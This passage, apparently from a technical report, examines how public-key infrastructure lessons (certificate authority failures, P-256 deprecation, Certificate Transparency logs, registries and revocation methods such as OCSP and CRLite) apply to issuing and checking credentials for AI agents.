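|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A block list sent to running browsers, with no update or restart | Nobody |
| Python programs that use the certifi package | A new package dated 19 October | Whoever maintains the program |
| curl, a command-line download tool | A new list of roots dated 20 October | Whoever maintains the system |
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers | New releases of three versions | Whoever runs the server |
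| The Go programming language | New releases of two versions | Developers, who then had to rebuild their programs |
| Bun, an alternative to Node.js | Still pending in the website's list | Bun's developers first, then its users |

AI agents often run on this kind of software. Suppose the operator of the booking agent made a standard copy of the program, including its list of roots, in June 2026 and starts every new instance from that copy. An instance that starts in December will still trust eMudhra's intermediates. An attacker who can divert its traffic could then forge a certificate for the airline's website and collect the payment details. A person might see an odd page and stop, but an agent is unlikely to notice if the forged site returns the data it expects.

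The airline has the same weakness when it checks agents. Its servers verify agent credentials with Python, Go or Node.js programs, so a fix in Chrome wouldn't help if an agent issuer lost its key. The airline would have to learn of the problem, then find and update every program that trusted the issuer. An agent system therefore needs its own way to tell relying parties to stop trusting an issuing key, and their software needs to check for these notices without waiting for a new release.

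### Chrome's withdrawal of P-256

eMudhra could have avoided its problem by generating better keys. Nothing an authority does with its own keys can help if the algorithm is weak, and a spare key of the same type would be no safer.

P-256 is an elliptic curve that uses 256-bit numbers. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning.

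Google's only stated reason was "increased urgency" in moving the web to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, points out that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. The day before, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but the agencies did not name an algorithm.

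Cryptographers have tried to work out what the agencies meant. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. That would include both P-256 and Ed25519. Martin reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" for any attack that beats the intended level of security, which for P-256 is about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break but still be impractical.

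The NSA's warning may simply reflect the absence of P-256 from its approved list since 2015. The agency tells organisations to look for any algorithm not on its lists, but *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind and leaves out others that are perfectly sound. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was "no immediate threat". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, saw no sign that the browser makers believed in a practical attack, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

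Mozilla is also moving away from P-256, though it has not set a date. It had no inside information either, but *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes its cryptographers as assuming a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers. They thought well-equipped states could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets as a result. An authority's signing key is such a target, because an attacker who breaks it can impersonate any site. Replacing these keys first is sensible even if the rumours turn out to be exaggerated.

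The change will be large but probably not very disruptive. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 affected authority certificates, belonging to eight of the 43 authorities in Chrome's program. About 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on them, and Google's authority accounts for most of that share. Nearly all of these website certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will get a replacement at a normal renewal. Chrome does not yet check the websites' own keys. According to AsiaOne, just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

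Hurst, who founded Google's authority, defends its original choice of P-256. P-256 signatures are smaller and faster to check than those of the larger curve P-384, and experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time. They did not plan for P-256 to come under suspicion first. Authorities that had already set up intermediates on another curve are now better prepared. Amazon's has 35 intermediates on other curves and 27 on P-256, while all nine of Google's elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256.

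### Agent specifications that fix one algorithm

Authorities have 102 days to make the change. That is feasible because browsers and servers have long supported alternatives such as P-384 and RSA, an older algorithm that does not use curves. Agent systems might not have such alternatives. Suppose a specification requires every agent to sign with Ed25519, and researchers then publish a practical attack on that algorithm. An operator cannot switch to another algorithm alone, because software that follows the specification will reject any other kind of signature. The standards body has to publish a new version, programmers have to add it to their libraries, and operators and services have to install the updated libraries. Until operators and services have both done so, each service must either refuse all agents or accept credentials that anyone with enough computing power can forge.

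Chrome's deadline does not apply to private authorities, so operators that issue their own agents' credentials will have to set their own dates.

A good argument for fixing one algorithm is that it is easier to implement correctly and prevents an attacker from picking the weakest option. In 2015 the researcher Tim McLean showed that several software libraries used whichever algorithm a signed token specified, and that some accepted "none", which let an attacker write any token and leave it unsigned.

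A specification can allow replacement without this flaw by defining numbered suites, each with one algorithm and no options, and requiring all software to support at least two. The relying party should learn which suite an issuer uses from the issuer's published key record and ignore any suite named in the credential. The two suites should use different mathematics, because a new attack on P-256 might also work on P-384. Valsorda thinks P-384 and RSA could serve as stopgaps and recommends moving to post-quantum algorithms as soon as possible.

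Post-quantum signatures can make an agent's delegation token too large for some web servers to accept. The Chrome Root Program says that one of these signatures can be more than 20 times as large as those in common use. A P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, so a token with five of them, one for each step of a delegation, needs 320 bytes for signatures. At 20 times the size, it would need 6,400 bytes, or about 8,500 once encoded as text. Several common web servers reject request headers larger than about 8,000 bytes by default. A designer who tests a token format only with today's small signatures may not discover the problem until an emergency replacement.

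Signatures also matter after their credentials expire. If a traveller disputes a purchase two years later, the airline may rely on a signed record of the traveller's approval. If the signature algorithm has since been broken, the traveller could plausibly claim that someone forged the record last week. The airline can guard against this by sending a hash of each record to an independent timestamping service when the record arrives.

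### A checklist for issuing keys

A reviewer can ask an agent issuer for evidence of each of the following:

1. The root's key is offline. It should be on equipment that never connects to a network, and staff should use it only to sign intermediates. Each online intermediate should have a short life, a fixed set of names and a limit on signatures per hour.
2. Outsiders witness key generation and test the result. eMudhra's staff had a script, and the script seems to have been the problem, so watching people follow it would not have been enough. A witness should use separate software to try the first few million values of k. The issuer should also publish each public key some weeks before using it, so that people like Wayne can test it.
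3. The logs are somewhere the issuer's administrators can't change them. Every signature and every activation of a key should produce an entry there immediately. Someone should compare these entries each day with the hardware module's own count.
4. A second issuer is ready. Relying parties should already accept it, and it should use different key-generation software and a different algorithm, so that one fault cannot disable both. A contract with a company that nobody's software trusts yet does not count.
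5. The algorithms are replaceable. The issuer should demonstrate this by getting a credential from its second suite accepted by a real service.
6. The issuer has rehearsed replacing everything. It should move all its agents to the second issuer at least once a year, withdraw the old key and record how long it takes for the last relying party to reject it.

Short-lived credentials make part of the rehearsal easy. If an agent's credential lasts an hour, the agent will get one from the new issuer within the hour without anyone reinstalling anything. Changing what relying parties trust takes longer, because the issuer does not control their software. DigiCert advises customers against pinning, which means writing particular root or intermediate certificates into their programs, because a routine change of certificates can then interrupt service.

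This advice conflicts with the defence against registry hijacks in which services remember an operator's keys and delay trusting new ones. The delay would also apply to a legitimate emergency replacement. The operator can avoid it by publishing a hash of its spare key in advance, as in KERI. It must generate the spare separately, or an intruder who steals the first key may get both.

A small company that runs a few agents can rent a signing service from a cloud provider instead of holding key ceremonies with outside witnesses. The provider will generate the keys with well-tested equipment, and the company can send its logs to an account at another provider. The company should still keep its root key offline and practise replacing it, because the cloud provider cannot tell the airlines and hotels the company deals with which key to trust next.

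## Keeping public logs and registries of agent credentials

DigiNotar could not list the certificates its intruder had signed, because its only records were on servers the intruder controlled. Engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency (CT) in 2011, the year of that break-in. CT puts website certificates in public logs that several organisations run. These logs can help the owner of a name discover a false certificate, but they can't prevent one from being issued. Agent operators will want the same help, since anyone with a false credential for travel.example could make bookings in the travel company's name.

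### How a certificate gets into a log

1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that it leads up to a root the log recognises. Without this check, anyone could flood the logs with worthless entries.
3. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
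4. The authority adds the timestamps to the real certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. The logs publish the entry. Programs called monitors download new entries and alert domain owners to certificates for their names.
6. When a browser connects to the site, it checks that the certificate has enough timestamps from logs that the browser's maker has approved. If it doesn't, the browser shows an error instead of the page.

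Chrome and Safari require two timestamps from public logs on a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three on a longer one. Chrome has applied the rule to all new certificates since April 2018, and desktop Firefox began enforcing a similar one in February 2025. Browsers reject certificates that break these rules. According to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), they were rejecting more than 150,000 certificates that authorities had issued in a single week.

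### Checking a log without downloading it

A log is supposed to add entries and never change or remove them. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree so that outsiders can check this cheaply. Suppose a log has four entries. It computes a hash of each one, h1 to h4, and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

h12 = hash(h1, h2)

h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)

Changing any entry would change the root. The log regularly signs a tree head, which contains the current number of entries and the current root.

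An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the log supplies h4 and h12. The person checking computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the signed root.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Thirty levels are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these total 960 bytes, compared with 32 gigabytes to download the hashes of all the entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

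A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. If the log grows from four entries to six, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with h56, the hash covering entries 5 and 6. Someone who saved the old root needs only h56 to compute the new one. If the log's operator had altered entry 2, the result would not match the new signed root.

Browsers normally skip the inclusion proof when they load a page, partly because querying a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting. They rely on the promise in the timestamp that the certificate will be logged, and monitors check whether this happens.

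### Different views for different people

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing a victim's software one that includes a false certificate for shop.example and the shop's monitor one that doesn't. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots would prove the fraud, but someone would have to see both.

Witnesses make it much harder for a log to show different histories to different users. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains, a witness checks that a log only ever adds entries, and witnesses working together make sure that everyone sees the same history. A witness keeps the last tree head it saw from each log. When the log publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is correct. It does not read the entries, so it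 will sign a tree that contains a false certificate, and monitors are still needed to find that certificate.

The airline's software and the operator's monitor must also rely on some of the same witnesses. If the airline trusts witnesses A and B while the monitor trusts C and D, the log can show each pair a different tree. Everybody could instead use the same five witnesses and require signatures from at least four. Any two groups of four have at least three witnesses in common, so a log would need three dishonest witnesses to show two histories. Requiring only three signatures would reduce the minimum overlap to one witness.

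### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Some devices encrypt their connection to it and check a certificate for that address. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives each certificate's history.

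Fina said it was testing its issuing system and someone entered the wrong address. The certificates do look like tests. They name domains such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered, and at least one names an invented company, TEST D.D. But Fina signed them with its real key, so any software that trusted Fina would have accepted them. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. On the morning of 18 July 2025, it revoked one, issued another four minutes later, revoked that one, and then issued a third that stayed valid until September.

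All twelve certificates were in the public logs, the first for more than 18 months. Fina had only about 200 unexpired website certificates in September 2025, so one person could have read the whole list in an afternoon.

Cloudflare should have noticed the certificates, because it runs CT logs and offers customers a service that warns them about new certificates for their domains. It said it missed them partly because its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also said that it has too many names for its staff to have reviewed every alert, and that it had not turned alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy.

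The news spread slowly even after people outside Cloudflare spotted the certificates. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received reports through its programme for security researchers on 2 September and early on 3 September, but its staff misjudged both. Cloudflare began investigating later that day, after a message to a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

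Once people started looking, they replied to Zhang with more examples, including a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2 (an address registered to Oracle) and others with private network addresses or spaces in the domain names.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft included Fina in its list of trusted authorities, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Fina said the private keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

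The discovery also depended on luck. Most software that looks up domain names accepts certificates without CT timestamps, so these certificates would have worked even if Fina had never logged them. An attacker with Fina's stolen key would have kept them out of the logs. Agent credentials will have the same weakness unless the airline's software refuses any credential without proof of logging.

Someone must also watch the log. After the registry hijacks of autumn 2026, Google searched the logs and found other victims, but few organisations have a team that can do this. An agent operator can avoid Cloudflare's problem with noisy alerts by keeping a list of every credential it requests. A program can then check the log against the list and raise an alarm only when the log shows a credential that isn't listed. The operator should test the alarm by occasionally requesting a credential and leaving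 it off the list. People who run agents at home won't do any of this, so the maker of their agent software would have to do it for them.

### When a log fails

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how one wrong bit destroyed a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed the root hash of the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different value from the one the log had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit of the entry's hash had flipped before the log signed the root, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

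The operator could not repair the log. Doing so would have required finding a different certificate that produced the faulty hash, which is computationally infeasible. The operator also could not sign a corrected root, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries are what a dishonest operator would produce. The log stopped accepting entries, and browser makers prepared to retire it.

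Websites kept working after one log failed because their certificates had timestamps from more than one log. Chrome and Apple required at least one timestamp from a log they still approved. The other timestamps only had to come from logs that were approved when they issued them.

Log failures are fairly common. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 permanently ended the log's operation. Six happened because logs issued timestamps before adding the entries, and another six because of their storage databases. Ayer recommends that a log save its new signed tree head before returning a timestamp. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of issuing timestamps for entries it may fail to add. Together with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, this change would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the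 failures.

An agent system should likewise start with several logs run by different operators. If it has only one, a hardware fault could force every airline to either refuse all agents or accept unlogged credentials.

### Why agents also need a registry

A log records what an issuer signed and when. After a bad booking, an airline is likely to want to know who is responsible for the agent today, which is hard to find in a log. The company running the agent may have changed its name, sold its travel business or shut the agent down since the issuer signed the credential. A registry lists who is responsible now, so somebody must be able to change its entries. Changeable entries make a registry more useful than a log for finding the responsible person, but also easier to corrupt.

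*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the NANDA index for billions or even trillions of agents. It splits the information about each agent into two parts. The central index holds a short signed record with the agent's identifier and web addresses for further information. A longer document, called AgentFacts, describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and who has certified it. The agent's operator can update this document without changing the index. Companies can also keep their own registries and have the index point to them, so Raskar and colleagues call the arrangement a "quilt".

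The proposal limits each index record to 120 bytes, which looks too small. The signature takes up 64 bytes and the main web address in the proposal's example takes up the other 56, leaving no room for the agent's identifier. A post-quantum signature would be many times larger than the whole record.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry for "A-corps", which are corporations that AIs run and humans own. The registry would list each corporation's owners and public keys. It could also list each agent's authority, such as permission to commit the corporation to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A seller would check the agent's signature and authority against the registry during the transaction. Because the registry covers corporations and their authorised keys, it would not need an entry for every short-lived copy of an agent.

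| | CT log | NANDA index | A-corp registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write to it | Anyone with a certificate from a recognised authority | Individuals directly; companies directly or through their own registries | A state or federal registrar, presumably using information from the owners |
| Who corrects it | Nobody; a mistaken entry stays | Companies for their own agents, and issuers for claims they signed | Unspecified, but probably the registrar or a court |
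| What happens when it is offline | Existing certificates still work, but monitors miss new entries | Saved records work until they expire, which is one hour in the example | Sellers can't confirm an agent's keys or limits unless they have saved copies |

Both registry proposals need more detail on how entries are corrected. Raskar and colleagues leave dispute procedures for future work and ask whether agents should be able to update their own metadata. Letting them do so freely would be risky, because an attacker who takes control of an agent could rewrite the description that others use to judge it. A safer rule would let the agent change its network address but require a separate key held by the operator for changes to its owner or permissions.

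A false change of owner could do more harm than a false credential because it would send complaints and lawsuits to the wrong person. Registries should record every change of ownership in a public log and notify the previous owner before the transfer takes effect. Arbel and colleagues say that a change of ownership should count only once it is on public record.

A few browser makers can require CT for most of the web, but no comparable group decides which agents airlines and shops accept. Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. They argue voluntary checks would not be enough, because some sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check.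 A law could start with large payments and health records, where unidentified agents can do the most harm.

### Receipts from the services an agent uses

A log of credentials does not show what an agent did with them. The operator usually has its own records of that, but it could alter them, and so could an attacker who took control of the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses should keep the evidence. In the flight-booking example, the design would work like this:

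1. The traveller's authorisation token contains a public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. After selling the ticket, the airline writes a short receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
3. The airline encrypts the receipt with the traveller's key, signs it and sends it to a public log.
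4. The traveller later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Each receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the transaction. In tests on a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds.

Figuera's rule for stolen keys judges a receipt by the time at which the log added it. Suppose a thief steals the airline's signing key and the airline revokes it on 10 March. On 12 March the thief forges a receipt and dates it 20 February. If the traveller's software went by the date on the receipt, it would accept the forgery. Under Figuera's rule, the software rejects it because the log added it on 12 March, after the key was revoked. Genuine receipts that the log added before 10 March remain valid.

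The rule does not catch forgeries that the thief logs before the airline revokes the key. It can also reject genuine receipts. Figuera suggests that services send receipts to the log in the background to avoid delaying customers, so a receipt that the airline signed shortly before revoking the key might reach the log afterward.

A log's timestamps also can't be trusted if someone steals its signing key. In May 2020 an attacker broke into DigiCert's Log Server 2 through flaws in the software that managed it and may have obtained its key, which could have been used to sign timestamps with false dates. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the attacker had not used the key and did not seem to realise it was there. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that Chrome would retire the log but still count its older timestamps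 towards the number each certificate needs, because removing the log entirely would have broken millions of certificates. For receipts, witnesses could add the time to their own signatures, so that a thief would need to steal several keys to backdate an entry.

Figuera acknowledges other gaps. An agent that acts without using a participating service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. A log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. The traveller could download the whole log or search several logs, but both take more work. The biggest obstacle is that no service issues these receipts yet, and services have little reason to start. Figuera's most promising suggestion is to make payment depend on a receipt, because payment networks already set conditions for the merchants that use them.

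### The volume of agent credentials

A single operator that runs 10,000 agent instances at a time and gives each a new credential every hour would issue 240,000 credentials a day, or about 88 million a year. That is more than Yeti 2022 contained when it failed. Logs of web certificates already have trouble handling far fewer entries than many such operators would produce. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log lost entries in March 2025, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, blamed the number of certificates.

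Proofs would stay small even in a log with a trillion entries, at about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, each. Storing the entries and having monitors read them all would take far more resources. The log would also need to publish quickly, because if it took 24 hours to publish an entry, monitors would see a false one-hour credential only after it had expired.

Newer log designs help with both problems. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that, after a year-long trial, the Static CT API made very large logs more efficient and easier to run. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) goes further and makes logging part of issuing. The authority signs a tree of new certificates, so one signature can cover a large batch, and each certificate carries its own inclusion proof. If an agent issuer put 100,000 credentials in each batch, a proof would need 17 hashes,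 or 544 bytes. Agents would have to wait for the next batch, so an issuer that serves very short tasks would need to sign one every few seconds.

*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) says Chrome plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates for post-quantum cryptography. The design also allows pruning, which transparency.dev describes as dropping entries that are no longer relevant while keeping the tree intact. Pruning suits websites, whose owners rarely care about certificates that expired years ago. But a traveller may dispute an agent's purchase long after the agent's credential has expired, so an agent log should give operators time to save their own entries and proofs before deleting anything.

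The simplest way to reduce the volume is to log fewer things publicly. Operator credentials and issuing keys last for months and would do the most damage if someone forged them, so they belong in public logs. The operator can record its instances' credentials in a private tree and publish only the root, perhaps once a minute. In a dispute, it can reveal one entry and prove that the entry was there at the time. But outsiders can't search a private tree for false credentials. If an attacker stole the operator's key, the operator would have to spot the extra entries, and an airline would still need an inclusion proof with each credential to be sure that the attacker hadn't issued it without recording it in the tree.

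### What a public log reveals

Anyone can search CT logs, so they already expose the names of internal company systems. Agent logs could expose much more. If two rival companies start issuing credentials for each other's agents, an observer might guess that they are planning a merger. An entry showing that someone's personal agent has access to a cancer clinic would suggest that the person is a patient there, which is far more private.

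The contents of Figuera's receipts are encrypted, but anyone can still read which service signed each receipt and a reference computed from the agent's token. If an agent uses one token for a clinic, a law firm and an airline, anyone can see that the three receipts belong together. Using a separate token for each service prevents this, but the traveller then has to keep every token to find the receipts later.

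If the log publishes only a hash of each credential, an observer could still hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Adding a random value to each credential before hashing it prevents this, but it also prevents the travel company from finding a false credential for travel.example. Encrypting each entry for the rightful owner doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker who had obtained a false credential would encrypt the entry with a different key.

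The operator's domain name therefore has to stay readable in the public log. This does little harm to most operators. A travel company, for example, wants people to know that it runs booking agents. The entry can leave out the principal, the task and the services the agent may contact. A company with a secret project can use a separate domain with a meaningless name, and a person who runs an agent at home can appear under the domain of the intermediary that checked their identity. That intermediary would then have to watch the log for all its customers, and would know which customer each entry belongs to.

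## Revoking a credential so that it stops working

Suppose an engineer at the travel company discovers that someone has copied the booking agent's private key. The company asks the issuer to revoke the credential, and the issuer agrees. This doesn't change the credential. Its signature is still correct and it may not expire for weeks, so airlines and hotels will keep accepting it until their software receives notice that it has been revoked.

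Certificate authorities and browser makers have for decades had the same trouble revoking certificates after a website's key is stolen. They tried downloadable lists, live checks and lists built into browsers, but most of these methods failed to protect most users. They are now shortening certificate lifetimes so that they rely less on revocation.

### Revocation lists and live checks

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which an authority lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of its list, and a browser has to download the whole list to check one certificate.

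Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) downloaded 2,800 lists of revoked certificates every day for six months for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. Entries averaged 38 bytes. The list for the median certificate was 51 KB, which was slow to fetch on a phone, and Apple's longest list was 76 MB. A browser can reuse a saved list, but that list omits any certificate the authority has revoked since.

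The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the authority about a single certificate. The signed answer is usually smaller than 1 KB, but the browser has to wait for it. Mozilla's *CRLite* gives the median delay in Firefox as 100 milliseconds. The request also shows the authority which site someone is visiting and from which internet address. Browsers usually sent these requests unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read them too. Fox-IT could count the internet addresses of DigiNotar's victims because their browsers had sent DigiNotar such requests.

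With stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and sends it to visitors with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem. But each site's administrator had to turn stapling on, and few did. Liu and colleagues found in March 2015 that only 3% of certificates were used solely on servers that supported it. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* gave a higher figure of 24% in 2014.

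### Why soft-fail does not stop an attacker

If the authority's server doesn't answer, most browsers accept the certificate anyway. This is soft-fail, and it makes the check useless against the attacks that matter most. Suppose a thief has stolen the private key of shop.example and controls the Wi-Fi in a café:

1. A customer in the café opens shop.example, and the thief diverts the connection to another server.
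2. That server presents the shop's real certificate and uses the stolen key to prove that it holds the matching private key.
3. The customer's browser sends an OCSP request to the certificate authority over the same Wi-Fi.
4. The thief discards the request.
5. The browser gets no answer, accepts the certificate and loads the thief's page.

To impersonate a website, a thief has to divert its visitors' traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. Ordinary stapling doesn't help, because the thief's server can leave out the stapled answer and the browser will fall back on soft-fail. Engineers added an option called Must-Staple, which marks a certificate as one that browsers should refuse if it comes without a stapled answer. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP*, a very small percentage of its subscribers used the option.

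Liu and colleagues ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The tests varied the chain of certificates, the position of revoked certificates in the chain, and which of four ways the status servers failed. No combination passed every test. Internet Explorer 11 was the only browser that refused the connection outright when it couldn't get the status of a website's own certificate. Firefox never downloaded revocation lists, and Chrome on a Mac checked only Extended Validation certificates online. No mobile browser checked for revocation. The Android browsers requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when they showed that a certificate had been revoked.

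Browser makers chose soft-fail because, if browsers refused every certificate they couldn't check, a fault at one authority's status server would make all its customers' sites unreachable, and attackers would have a good reason to flood that server with traffic. Liu and colleagues replied that authorities could spread copies of their signed answers over many servers, and that refusing unchecked certificates would put pressure on unreliable authorities. Liu and colleagues were right about the security, but a browser maker that acted alone would have lost users to browsers that still loaded the page. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers still treat OCSP as soft-fail.

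When an airline checks a booking agent, a thief with the agent's key can connect to the airline from anywhere but probably has no control over the airline's connection to the issuer. To prevent the check, the thief would have to overload the issuer's status server or wait for it to break down. This is harder than blocking requests in a café, but a successful attack would disable the check at every airline and hotel at once. But when the agent checks the airline's certificate, it is in the same position as the customer in the café.

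### What website owners did after Heartbleed

None of these methods helps if nobody asks for revocation. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL. Anyone could send a vulnerable server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 KB of the server's memory in reply. This memory sometimes included the server's private key. The software didn't log these messages, so owners couldn't tell whether someone had stolen their keys. They needed to update the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

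In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used weekly scans of the internet to check whether owners of popular websites had replaced and revoked certificates whose keys might have leaked through the Heartbleed bug. They identified 107,712 such certificates. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced only 27% of them and revoked only 13%.

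In 60% of the certificate replacements that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, the owner hadn't revoked the old certificate, so a thief could still use it. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020. Another 4.1% of the replacements reused the old key, so they achieved nothing.

The certificate authorities were probably not the main cause of the delay, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old. Revocations fell sharply every weekend, which suggests that they were delayed until someone came back to work. An agent issuer can remove some of this dependence on people by letting a single report of a stolen key both revoke the old credential and start its replacement. The operator's monitoring software should be able to send that report on any day, including weekends.

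The few owners who did revoke made revocation lists larger and more expensive to distribute. Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014) reports that Cloudflare revoked its customers' old certificates all at once, adding almost 134,000 entries to a single GlobalSign list. The list grew from 22 KB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare estimated that browsers downloading it generated 40 gigabits of extra traffic per second, which would have cost about $400,000 a month at average prices.

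### Lists that browsers download in advance

A browser can avoid both the delay and the thief in the café if it has the revocation data before it connects. Google's version, CRLSets, is a short list that Chrome downloads regularly. Google originally limited it to 250 KB, so it had to omit nearly all revocations. Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35% of them. In the period they studied, up to March 2015, CRLSets peaked at about 25,000 entries after Heartbleed, far fewer than Cloudflare had added to GlobalSign's list alone.

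Mozilla's OneCRL lists revoked intermediate certificates. There are so few intermediates that a short list can include every revoked one, and a stolen intermediate key does far more damage than a stolen website key. Chrome and Firefox also used lists sent directly to browsers to block eMudhra's intermediates on the day of the report.

CRLite, which Firefox now uses, covers ordinary website certificates as well. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, describes how Mozilla made it small enough. On 31 October 2024 there were about 903 million unexpired certificates, of which authorities had revoked 8.7 million. At 38 bytes per entry, an ordinary list of the revoked ones would take up about 330 MB. CRLite uses two filters instead:

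1. The first filter answers "possibly revoked" for every revoked certificate, but also for about one in 64 of the others. It needs six bits for each revoked certificate, or about 6.5 MB.
2. About 14 million good certificates get the wrong answer from the first filter. Mozilla knows which ones they are, because it can test the filter on every certificate in the public logs.
3. The second filter separates these 14 million from the 8.7 million revoked ones. It needs one bit for each, or about 2.8 MB.

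That makes about 9.3 MB in total. Some authorities revoke certificates much more often than others, so Schanck grouped certificates by authority, which reduced the file to 7.0 MB, or about 6.4 bits per revoked certificate. The method depends on Certificate Transparency, because the second filter can correct the first one's errors only if Mozilla has a list of all the certificates.

Firefox has used CRLite on desktop computers since version 137. It downloads about 300 KB a day and updates every 12 hours. CRLite reached Android in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Enable CRLite on mobile*. In Schanck's trial it covered 93% of the certificates users encountered, and Schanck thinks most of the rest were too new to be in the data.

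Chrome's list is still selective. Mozilla found that it contained about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Since 2024 Chrome has included certificates that their authorities marked as having a compromised key, and it should block them within 24 to 48 hours. This method depends on reliable marks, and after Heartbleed they were not reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.18% of the revocations they attributed to Heartbleed gave key compromise as the reason, although practically all of them were due to compromised keys. Mozilla's decision to include everything is therefore safer.

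Programs other than browsers get little benefit from any of this, as the eMudhra incident showed. The standard encryption libraries of Python and Go don't check revocation unless a programmer adds the check. *Atlas* (2026), a design for connected devices such as sensors, shows how to add one. Each manufacturer publishes a small filter of revoked device certificates. The devices connect through gateways, which download the filters and check every connection locally, without contacting an authority. An airline's servers could do the same with filters from issuers of agent credentials.

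### Let's Encrypt closes its OCSP service

On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service and began publishing revocations only in lists. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who was visiting which site, but it might have done so by accident or because a government forced it to.

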